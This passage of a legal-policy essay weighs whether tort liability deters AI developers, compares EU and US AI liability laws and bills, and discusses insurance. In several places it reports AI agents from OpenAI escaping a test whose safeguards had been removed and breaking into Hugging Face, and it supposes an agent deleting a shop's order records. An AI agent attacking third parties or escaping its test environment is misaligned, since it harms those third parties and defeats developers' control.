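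Frakes and Gruber (2019) examined a much larger reduction in liability. Active-duty members of the US armed forces can't sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that some of the care doctors provide for fear of lawsuits does little good. The study is weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody could sue, because military hospitals also treat patients who can sue, and staff may keep the same habits for everyone.

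The content of the legal standard may matter more than the size of the damages. *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found signs that treatment improved when states held doctors to a higher standard of care, but found no decline in treatment after states capped damages. Doctors can learn what to do differently from a higher standard but not from a larger award, which only gives them another reason to avoid being sued. Courts have not settled how much testing an AI agent needs, so developers currently get little such guidance.

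Obstetric care also seems to improve when states limit joint and several liability, which can make any one defendant pay for the whole loss. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results showing improvement after such limits, three showing no clear effect and none showing harm. Perhaps doctors are more careful when they can't rely on a richer hospital to pay the damages. If so, Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to apply joint and several liability to generative AI might make some defendants less careful.

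### Safer products and missing products

A manufacturer can respond to liability by researching safer designs or by leaving the market. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) reports evidence of both responses among large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Average liability costs raised research spending relative to firm size by 15%, but very high liability costs reduced innovation.

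Viscusi and Moore compared different firms over the same period, so part of the pattern may have another cause. Makers of hazardous products, for example, might both pay more for liability insurance and need more research. More research doesn't guarantee fewer injuries either. Still, the result fits the prediction that a manufacturer will invest in research when it has to pay for the harm its products still cause.

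Liability that falls on a distant supplier can discourage innovation, as happened with medical implants. Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and injured patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied its material. Other suppliers saw that they could be sued too and stopped selling to implant makers. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patenting of implants fell by 36% compared with other medical devices, even with jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits, excluded. Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

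Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI, where many small companies depend on a few large suppliers. If a building-management company went bankrupt after a series of falls, injured pedestrians would seek compensation from the AI developer, which might stop supplying its model for heating systems. But DuPont sold a general-purpose material and had no part in designing the implants, whereas the developer trains the model and can correct its flaws. An exemption like the one that made sense for DuPont could remove a useful incentive for the developer to correct them.

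A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced a major group of lawsuits over a type of device, its likelihood of applying to introduce a new device of that type fell by about 40%. Its competitors' likelihood fell by about half as much. The lawsuits lasted seven years on average, and applications recovered from about the second year after they ended. The companies didn't cut back on other types of device or file fewer patents.

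Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits also appeared to be safer. They had fewer reported injuries and deaths, and serious incidents made up a smaller share of all reports. But Galasso and Luo didn't know how often doctors used each device, so less use could explain part of the decline. Companies also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits.

Some companies may have delayed better designs because a patient's lawyer could use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. Patients treated in the meantime would have received the older devices. Liability can therefore both encourage safety research and delay the use of its results.

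### What AI developers have changed

AI companies have changed their products after lawsuits too. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued as well. In November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

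These changes address the kind of harm the families alleged, but it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to them. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and the deaths received wide press coverage. Character.AI attributed its decision to news reports and questions from regulators. That is weak evidence against the influence of the lawsuits, because a company being sued has good reason not to link a design change to the case.

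Publicity can improve safety without liability. Galasso and Luo cite their earlier finding that news coverage of accidents with CT scanners led the whole industry to innovate more, especially in reducing radiation. Lawsuits also generate publicity, so part of their effect may come from news coverage rather than damages. OpenAI introduced parental controls before any court had ordered it to pay the Raines. If the lawsuit prompted the change, it did so through the prospect of paying or through publicity.

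The breach of Hugging Face raises the same problem. No one sued over the breach until ten weeks after OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own, so the acknowledgement wasn't a response to a lawsuit, though OpenAI may have expected one. Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its own agents in October 2026, shortly after LASST sued OpenAI, but the breach had been in the news since July.

In November, California also sued OpenAI over the breach. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Because the state brought the case, its effect cannot be neatly separated from that of regulatory pressure. Suing one developer may still influence others, just as lawsuits over medical devices led competitors to introduce fewer products.

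Anthropic's warning about liability, which Kovacs reported, and Character.AI's bankruptcy filing show that companies have noticed the risk. But a company can warn investors or creditors about lawsuits without testing its agents more, and American companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks anyway.

Better evidence would require a comparison group. Cohen and Dehejia could compare states because each driver mostly faces one state's law, but a developer usually releases the same model everywhere. A more promising approach would be to compare features that have led to lawsuits with similar features that haven't, as Galasso and Luo did with types of medical device. Researchers would also need reliable counts of incidents, which developers don't publish consistently.

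### How AI agents differ from cars and medical devices

AI models change much faster than medical devices. If a lawsuit takes seven years, the developer will probably have replaced the model many times before the court rules, and may learn little about its current training method from a judgment about an old one. But a developer can correct a model far more quickly than a company can redesign an implant, and competition would make it costly to keep selling a flawed model until the case ended.

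Developers also have few past claims to help them estimate what an accident will cost them, whereas a car insurer can draw on millions of crashes. Lior expects insurers to set accurate premiums for AI only once its risks become more familiar, and until then a developer could easily overestimate or underestimate its liability. The evidence from doctors suggests that people may respond to their beliefs about the law even when those beliefs are wrong.

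Extreme accidents are even harder to study. Cohen and Dehejia could detect a 6% effect because tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year. Researchers have no similar count for a $10 billion accident that may happen once or never. The judgment-proof problem would also weaken the developer's incentive to prevent such an accident. Evidence that liability prevents common injuries therefore can't establish that it would prevent a disaster.

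Other differences suggest that liability could work better for AI agents than for doctors. An agent's log may help more than 2% of victims bring a claim, but only if they can see it. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let makers of some medical devices report problems through a system hidden from the public. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, while additional hidden reports had no effect. A developer may similarly avoid claims over accidents by keeping its agents' logs private.

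The small number of leading developers should also help liability make AI agents safer. A company whose model runs in thousands of buildings can expect repeated serious claims and treat them as a cost to reduce, whereas a doctor may never face one. The company can also fix a flaw for every customer at once.

### If liability deters very little

If liability does not make developers more careful, supporters of efficient loss allocation lose one of their main reasons for letting the courier sue. Some other benefit, such as compensation, would then have to justify the legal costs, and a public fund might provide compensation more cheaply. Supporters would also have more reason to rely on safety regulation, if it worked better.

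They would still have an argument based on activity levels, and the evidence that liability reduces activity is somewhat stronger. In many of the studies that Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed, caps on damages increased the number of doctors, which suggests that liability had been keeping some away. Material suppliers left the implant market, and device companies introduced fewer products while lawsuits continued. But medicine does a great deal of good, so less of it isn't necessarily an improvement, and the same may be true of AI agents.

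Under corrective justice, the developer in the careless case owes the courier $200,000 even if paying would never change how it tests a model. Supporters of corrective justice may welcome deterrence, as Schwartz argued, but their case for repair doesn't depend on it.

The finding that so few negligently injured patients sue is a more serious problem for supporters of corrective justice. If doctors wrong a hundred patients and only two bring claims, tort law leaves nearly all of those wrongs unrepaired, whatever its effect on doctors' incentives. For Gardner, such a failure would count against tort law itself. Supporters who want to keep lawsuits over AI agents therefore have to show that victims can find out what happened and afford to bring a claim.

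## Liability laws and bills compared

Legislators can make it easier to bring claims by changing what victims have to prove, which companies they can sue and who pays their lawyers. AI liability rules already differ on all three points, though most of the stricter rules are still proposals.

### What is law and what is proposed

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products put on the market after that date.

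The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over someone's carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness led to what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European who sues a careless user of an AI agent therefore still depends on national law.

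According to Forkast, California's AB 316, signed on 13 October 2025, stops developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that divides fault between developers and deployers. Nguyen and colleagues note that this rule applies only to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law, such as a claim by a job applicant whom an automated system unfairly rejected.

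Congress has several proposals before it but has passed none. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025 as a bill *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025). A year later Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which concerns hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had introduced it by 1 October. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

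Two other proposals are discussion drafts. Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a draft in early December. The Future of Life Institute's bill is a model text that any legislature could adopt.

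| Rule and status | Who can be sued | What the victim must prove | What excuses the defendant | Theory that best explains it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Product Liability Directive (national rules due 9 December 2026) | Manufacturers of products and components, and sometimes importers or sellers | A defect, harm and a causal link | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | Efficient loss allocation, or fair sharing of risk |
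| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Developers, deployers and users | Carelessness, with help on evidence and causation | Reasonable care | Corrective justice |
| California AB 316 (in force) | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever the underlying claim requires | Any ordinary defence except that the AI acted autonomously | Corrective justice |
| Colorado's 2026 law (enacted) | Developers and deployers, for discrimination | A breach of state antidiscrimination law | The other company's share of the fault | Corrective justice |
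| AI LEAD Act (introduced) | Mainly developers | Careless design or warnings, a broken warranty, or a dangerous defect | Reasonable care, but only against claims of carelessness | Both |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (introduced) | Developers and users, for hacking | Reckless design or deployment | Not having been reckless | Corrective justice, with some retribution |
| CLAIM Act (discussion draft) | Developers | That the developer's agent caused the harm | Reasonable care is no excuse | Efficient loss allocation |
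| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers | An unintended action by the model against a third party | The action was not against a third party | Efficient loss allocation |
| Future of Life Institute bill (model text) | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophic harm caused by the model | The harm or the model is below the threshold | Efficient loss allocation |

The last column shows which theory best fits each rule, not necessarily the reason its sponsors give. Durbin, for example, defended the AI LEAD Act partly by accusing "greedy" companies of putting profit before safety, an argument that a supporter of corrective justice could use, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. He also predicted that lawsuits would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", which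 an economist could cite in the law's favor.

### Blaming the machine in court

AB 316 creates no new claim, so the courier would still have to prove negligence or a product defect. A defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, that its AI didn't cause the injury or that the victim was partly at fault. In the case where everyone was careful, the developer would win in California by showing its test results, without arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

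Few developers seem to need the unpredictability defence that California has banned, since Ramakrishnan found none that had relied on it. The ban may still be useful as a precaution, because it rules out the argument before a court can accept it.

The banned defence is also hard to distinguish from a permitted one. A developer can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and the evidence for both arguments may be the same. AB 316 therefore matters most if courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. If they ask whether the exact sequence of events was foreseeable, a developer can use the permitted defence to make much the same argument as the banned one.

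### How strict is strict?

The EU directive and the AI LEAD Act both make developers liable for defective products even if they were careful, so liability depends largely on what counts as a defect.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release. They can presume a defect if a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, or if the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

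These presumptions would help the courier a great deal if the developer had hidden its testers' report. They might also help if nobody was careless, because pedestrians can reasonably expect a heated pavement not to freeze after a routine restart. The developer could reply that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the model, though countries may exclude this defence in some circumstances. But the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere. The developer would probably lose if an unusually thorough simulation could have found the dangerous combination of settings, even though no reasonable company would have run it.

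The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* lets victims sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, careless instructions or warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, and an unreasonably dangerous defect. A victim who claims careless design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The developer is liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it "exercised all possible care".

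But the bill doesn't define the defect that triggers this strict liability. If courts required proof of a reasonable alternative design, the courier would again have to prove something close to negligence. If they followed the EU in judging a product by what people can expect, even a careful developer could be liable. The bill does define "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer couldn't argue that emergent behaviour was never part of its design.

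Much like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, the bill would also let a court infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and nothing else was solely responsible. The bill would also settle whether AI counts as a product, which American courts are deciding case by case. In the lawsuit over the death of Megan Garcia's son, a court let a product liability claim against Character.AI go ahead, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

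The EU directive's preamble justifies liability without fault as a fair way to apportion the risks of modern technology. This reasoning is closer to Keating's argument about who profits from a risk than to Shavell's argument about activity levels, though both arguments would support the same rule.

### Recklessness and hacking

Senator Hawley backs both the AI LEAD Act, which can hold developers liable even when they were careful, and the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would hold developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness normally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so it is harder to prove than negligence.

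Hawley says the bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. A demanding standard makes sense for punishment, because people shouldn't go to prison for an ordinary mistake. It makes less sense for compensation, because someone whose data was exposed by a merely careless company has also been wronged and would need some other law to recover anything.

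Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, gives a different description of the bill, in which developers are liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That sounds like negligence rather than recklessness. The choice of standard could decide a case like the breach of Hugging Face, where OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for a test. A court could find that removing them was unreasonable without deciding what anyone knew. To find it reckless, the court would probably have to settle the dispute over what OpenAI understood when it took a compromised system offline in early July.

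The SAFE AI Act would avoid that dispute. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face fits this description well, since OpenAI hadn't asked its agents to attack anyone. The courier's fall fits less well. Nobody intended the cables to stay off, but it is hard to call a routine restart an action against a pedestrian.

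Fining or suing developers for accidents can discourage them from looking for accidents. The SAFE AI Act partly addresses this by combining liability with mandatory incident reports and civil penalties. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, by which time developers will have released many more models.

### Which company pays

Responsibility for an agent may be split among the model's developer, a cloud provider, a business that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out. Most of the American proposals simplify this by focusing on the developer.

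Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the deployer from the lawsuit, as long as the developer is a party and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is liable in its place and can try to recover the money later. This reduces the victim's risk from a developer's bankruptcy, but it may be hard on a small deployer, which could owe damages for a flaw it could not see or fix.

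The bill's definitions don't match the usual division of roles. A building manager who only uses an agent counts as a deployer, while a company that designs a heating service around someone else's model might count as a developer of that service. If the company is a developer, the courier could sue it for holding back urgent warnings until morning. If not, the bill wouldn't make it liable, because holding back warnings is careless but isn't intentional misuse. The courier might still have an ordinary negligence claim under state law, which the bill leaves in place except where the two conflict.

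When both companies are liable, the bill makes each of them "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This is confusing, because joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect the whole loss from either defendant. Courts might read the words as little more than proportionate liability. Colorado's rule raises a similar question. If each company owed only its own share, a rejected job applicant could not recover a bankrupt employer's share from the other company.

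Nguyen and colleagues think that dividing liability between a developer and a deployer is more a matter for contract law than tort law, because both are usually corporations that can negotiate who bears the risk. The AI LEAD Act would instead restrict these contracts by making any term that unreasonably limits a developer's liability unenforceable. The bill doesn't specifically mention clauses that require the deployer to reimburse the developer, and a developer could argue that such clauses don't affect the victim's rights.

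The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill would void contracts that make others indemnify a frontier developer. Its companion product liability bill would do the same, and would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. A ban on these clauses seems justified when thousands of small businesses buy on standard terms, but it is harder to justify when the deployer is a bank or a cloud company with good lawyers and more control over the agent than the developer has.

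### Which losses count

The EU directive protects only human beings, so Hugging Face couldn't use it. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, some damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The online shop that lost $100,000 when an agent deleted its order records would therefore get nothing, while someone whose family photographs were on the same server could claim.

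The AI LEAD Act covers many more kinds of loss. Its definition of "harm" includes financial and reputational injury, emotional distress and a highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior", so it would no longer matter whether the shop's records were property. But if a company owns the shop, it might not be able to sue. The bill's headings mention harm to a business, but it lists only individuals, groups of individuals and federal or state attorneys general as possible claimants. An owner who ran the shop in their own name could probably claim. Developers would still face far more claims than they do now, because one financial loss can lead to many others. On Ripstein's view, some of those claimants would have suffered no wrong, so corrective justice doesn't easily explain this part of the bill. Economists could support it to the extent that the losses are real and the developer could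 have prevented them.

Hugging Face might not be able to sue either, because it is a company. Even if it could, a design claim depends on what the developer could have done differently "at the time of sale or distribution", and the strict claim requires the product to have been defective at that time. OpenAI's agents escaped from its own test, so OpenAI could argue that it hadn't sold or distributed anything and that these claims don't apply. A law written for chatbots on the market can easily fail to cover accidents that happen before release.

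The bill would also cover any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Liability for earlier harms can't deter the conduct that caused them. Corrective justice can explain it if the developer had already wronged the victim, because the new law would then only help the victim enforce an existing duty to compensate. That reasoning doesn't extend to a careful developer that is liable only under the bill's strict liability rule, which didn't exist when it released its model.

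### A hundred deaths or a billion dollars

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability only for the worst accidents. The harm must include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. The model must also be a general-purpose system capable of such harm and trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations).

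The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, but a firm that uses explosives is strictly liable even for one cracked wall. Its liability depends on how dangerous the activity is, while liability under the institute's bill also depends on how much harm the activity causes. Under the bill, two developers could take the same risk with the same care, and only the one whose accident killed at least 100 people would have to pay.

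Because the bill counts harms over a 12-month period, the courier's right to compensation would depend on how many strangers in other cities had also been hurt. Suppose a careful developer's model leads to 499 serious falls in a year, each costing $200,000. The developer owes nothing under the bill. If there is one more fall, all 500 victims can claim, and the developer owes $100 million. Corrective justice can't explain this difference, since the extra fall changes nothing between the courier and the developer.

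One of the institute's reasons for strict liability is that victims can't see into a developer's files, which is as true of the courier as of the victims of a catastrophe. An economist could still defend a threshold as a way to save on legal costs and spare small companies, but it reserves strict liability for the accidents that a developer is least able to pay for. Chen and Hua's model supports the opposite approach of charging developers more for ordinary accidents, because developers can afford those.

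The bill's threshold for computing power is a rough measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold may eventually exclude models as dangerous as those it covers now. People harmed by a model below the threshold would have to rely on negligence or product liability, which the bill leaves in place.

Deployers, users, universities and infrastructure providers would be exempt. A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain liable for five years, including for versions that other people have modified, but only for catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable. Other frontier developers would be liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. The foreseeability test is somewhat more lenient on open models, but it reopens the argument about how precisely a developer has to foresee an accident.

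### The White House and existing law

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, agrees. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand (Eastland 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

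Bessent makes the economists' argument that developers will take care if they have to pay. But his description fits strict liability better than it fits the law the administration wants to keep, under which most victims have to prove carelessness or a defect. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a company has to be, and a developer that can't tell what it would owe has only a vague incentive to take care.

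Gabriel Weil warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, and a developer whose agent breaks into a company's systems on its own may not have intended the break-in. Vicarious liability doesn't clearly apply either, because no human employee committed the wrong.

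Weil is right about some cases but not most. If a company releases an agent that it knows is likely to break into other people's systems, a court can find the company negligent without finding criminal intent. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could already hold AI companies accountable. Roll Call reports that he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. The two positions are consistent, because even a flexible negligence law still requires negligence. Hawthorne, a lawyer, likewise writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger to third parties.

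The gap is widest when a careful company's agent causes a purely financial loss, because the victim can't show carelessness, may not be owed a duty of care, and has no human wrongdoer to blame.

The White House has not relied on lawsuits alone. On 29 September AI executives signed a set of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", but an injured bystander could not enforce them. Ten days later the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Read literally, that is stricter than any of the bills, but the Force gave victims no right to sue and threatened only unspecified consequences. By December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, which suggests that the administration did not think liability was enough.

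### The courier under two bills

The choice between fault-based and strict liability becomes clearer if the same courier sues under both. The AI LEAD Act's claims for careless design and warnings are fault-based, while the CLAIM Act draft would impose strict liability. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. The comparison assumes that the final version covers a fall on an icy pavement, which isn't certain for a bill about AI "misconduct".

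| Case | AI LEAD Act, claims of carelessness | CLAIM Act draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer ignored its testers' report | The developer pays $200,000 if the courier can prove carelessness | The developer pays $200,000 |
| Everyone was careful | The courier gets nothing | The developer pays $200,000 |
| Three companies each made a small mistake | The developer pays if its poor manual counts as careless | The developer pays $200,000 |

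In the careless case, the courier would use the month-long fix as the reasonable alternative design and the testers' report as proof that the developer knew about the risk. The courier should win under either bill, but winning is much more expensive under the AI LEAD Act. Suppose the courier must spend $120,000 on lawyers and experts to prove carelessness and has an even chance of success. Each side usually pays its own lawyers in the United States, so the cost would exceed the expected recovery of $100,000, and the courier would do better not to sue.

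The AI LEAD Act addresses this by letting a successful claimant recover reasonable legal costs. The courier would then have a 50% chance of receiving $320,000, or $160,000 on average, so suing would make sense. For a victim with a good case and little money, cost recovery may matter more than the definition of a defect. If the CLAIM Act cut the cost of proof to $30,000 and raised the chance of winning to 90%, the courier could expect a net gain of $150,000 without recovering legal costs.

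If everyone was careful, the bills lead to opposite results. The courier could still bring a separate claim under the AI LEAD Act for a dangerous defect, and might win if a court judged the model by what pedestrians can expect. Under the CLAIM Act, the developer would pay without the courier having to make that argument. But the deployer may be better placed to find hidden combinations of settings, so the developer would have to give it a reason to look, for example by charging less to deployers that share their logs.

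In the scattered-fault case, the AI LEAD Act would require a court to decide whether leaving a warning out of the manual was careless or only imperfect. The courier's claim under the bill would depend on the answer, because the bill doesn't cover the user's careless label and may not cover the deployer's late alerts. The CLAIM Act would spare the courier this dispute by making the developer pay for an accident to which all three companies contributed. Under corrective justice, that is acceptable only if the developer can then recover part of the money from the other two. An economist would also want the developer to have this right, because without it the deployer would save nothing by sending its alerts at once.

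## Insurance and compensation funds

A developer that loses to the courier under either bill may have its insurer pay the $200,000. The managers who ignored the testers' report would pay nothing, and the developer might pay only a higher premium the following year. One could then fairly question whether the developer itself has repaired the harm.

### When an insurer pays the debt

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory* (2024) that tort theorists have mostly ignored liability insurance, although they estimate that it pays as much as 80% to 85% of all tort damages in the United States. Insurers also run the defence and decide whether to appeal, so they influence which cases make new law, but theorists tend to treat them only as guarantors of payment.

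Gardner answered that an insurer can perform a policyholder's duty of repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* supports this by comparing the duty to an ordinary debt, which someone else can pay. Punishment is different, because nobody can justly serve another person's prison sentence or buy insurance against one.

This answer may be too broad, because it implies that the wealthy stranger who sent the courier a cheque could also have paid the debt by offering the money as settlement instead of as a gift. The insurer is still a better stand-in than the stranger because the developer arranged and paid for the cover in advance, but the insurer can't apologise on the developer's behalf.

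Abraham and Sharkey's more serious claim is that insurance has changed what courts count as a wrong and how much wrongdoers owe. Under the thin-skull rule, for example, a careless person pays for the whole injury even if the victim was unusually fragile. Abraham and Sharkey think this rule would not have survived without insurance, because a small mistake could have ruined an ordinary person.

Coleman argued in 1992 that insurance can't be a reason for imposing liability, since people buy liability insurance only because they may be liable. Weinrib and Ripstein would add, as Abraham and Sharkey acknowledge, that the thin-skull rule is harsh on the injurer but that leaving the loss with a blameless victim is harsher. These are good replies about what justifies a claim, but they don't answer the historical point, which matters because corrective justice takes its standards of care largely from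 the courts. If judges set those standards partly because insurance was available, then corrective justice also relies on standards based partly on insurance.

In *What is Insurance for Tort Law?* (2026), the insurance scholar Tom Baker finds that philosophers did consider insurance but deliberately set it aside. He tries to persuade them otherwise on terms they could accept, arguing that a right to repair is of little use against a defendant with no money, so insurers' decisions about which people and wrongs to cover help determine which victims get justice. Jotwell's review of the article adds that lawyers who work for a share of the damages favour claims that existing policies cover, usually for bodily injury or property damage. The online shop that lost its order records might therefore struggle to find a lawyer even if it had a good claim.

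Abraham and Sharkey want judges to hear evidence on whether a risk is insurable. Baker objects that insurers regularly cover uncertain risks and often can't tell in advance which ones will prove insurable, so judges are unlikely to do better. In 1991 California's highest court relied partly on worries about insurance when it limited strict liability for dangers nobody could have known about. A developer in the all-careful case would probably make the same argument about AI. Baker's objection seems right, since a market only a few years old is weak evidence of what insurers will eventually cover.

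### Which payments keep the link

Liability insurance keeps the legal link between injurer and victim. The courier still has to show that a particular company owes the money, and the insurer pays only what that company owes. If all three companies had been careful, the courier would get nothing under negligence law, even if they all had $1 billion of cover.

Insurance without liability probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they impose, because a company that can't be held liable has no liability to insure. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on a draft Californian report on frontier AI make this point, which is easy to overlook when governments treat insurance as a substitute for liability.

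The courier's own health or disability insurance, by contrast, pays because the courier is hurt, whether or not anybody did wrong. Subrogation, the insurer's right to claim its money back from a careless company, can then shift the loss to the injurer. In the case where everyone was careful, the insurer has nobody to claim from, so people who buy health insurance bear the cost.

A no-fault fund also pays without identifying a wrongdoer. It may collect a levy from all companies that run AI agents, but that doesn't establish that any particular company owes this courier anything.

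The case for strict liability is weaker when victims have their own insurance. Geistfeld argues, in an abstract posted by Robinette, that liability cover duplicates the insurance many victims already have, which raises the total cost of insurance. If the courier is insured, two policies cover the same broken hip. Subrogation can prevent double payment, but the two insurers then have to pay staff to dispute which of them bears the loss. The objection is weaker if the courier is uninsured, or if making the deployer liable would prevent enough falls to justify the cost.

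### Insurers as safety regulators

Insurance can weaken the incentive that liability creates, a problem called moral hazard. The deployer in the earlier example could spend $20,000 on a safeguard that cut the chance of a $1,000,000 harm from 5% to 1%. Suppose it is strictly liable and buys full cover at the same price with or without the safeguard. The safeguard would then save the deployer nothing, so the deployer wouldn't buy it.

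The insurer can restore the incentive by checking whether the deployer has the safeguard and setting the premium accordingly. If it charged $50,000 for cover without the safeguard and $10,000 with it, a deployer that spent $20,000 on the safeguard would save $40,000 in premiums. If the insurer couldn't check, it could make the deployer pay part of any loss. The deployer would buy the safeguard once its own share exceeded $500,000, because a four-point drop in the probability of a loss would then save it more than $20,000 on average. But a small deployer might not have $500,000, and it usually buys insurance to avoid a bill that large.

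Baker and Rick Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* describes other tools insurers use. They choose whom to cover, write conditions into policies, manage claims, advise customers on preventing losses, pay for research and deal with public regulators. An insurer could refuse to cover the heating agent until its deployer sent urgent alerts immediately, or require an audit whenever the developer updated the model.

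Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than the state because they have advantages in collecting and using the information that safety standards require. The law can then set simple rules, such as making a company liable for everything or for nothing, and leave insurers to work out the precautions. In *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, published by the Cato Institute, they add that insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, while government regulators aren't paid for performance.

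Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) argue that the hope that insurance can replace safety regulation is misleading. They accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard, but doubt that insurers usually achieve much more. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists the failures that sceptics have collected: insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information.

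Insurers may also have little reason to want fewer accidents overall. Abraham and Sharkey observe that the industry "wins by losing" in the long run, since more liability means companies buy more insurance. An insurer gains if its own customers have fewer accidents than it expected when it set their premiums. But once competition lowers premiums to match, the industry insures a smaller risk and collects less money.

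Cyber insurance gives each side some evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a standard precaution. It was cheap, well understood and easy to check, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether an AI agent will leave a pavement to freeze. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurance instead shows the limits of using liability and insurance to make AI safe.

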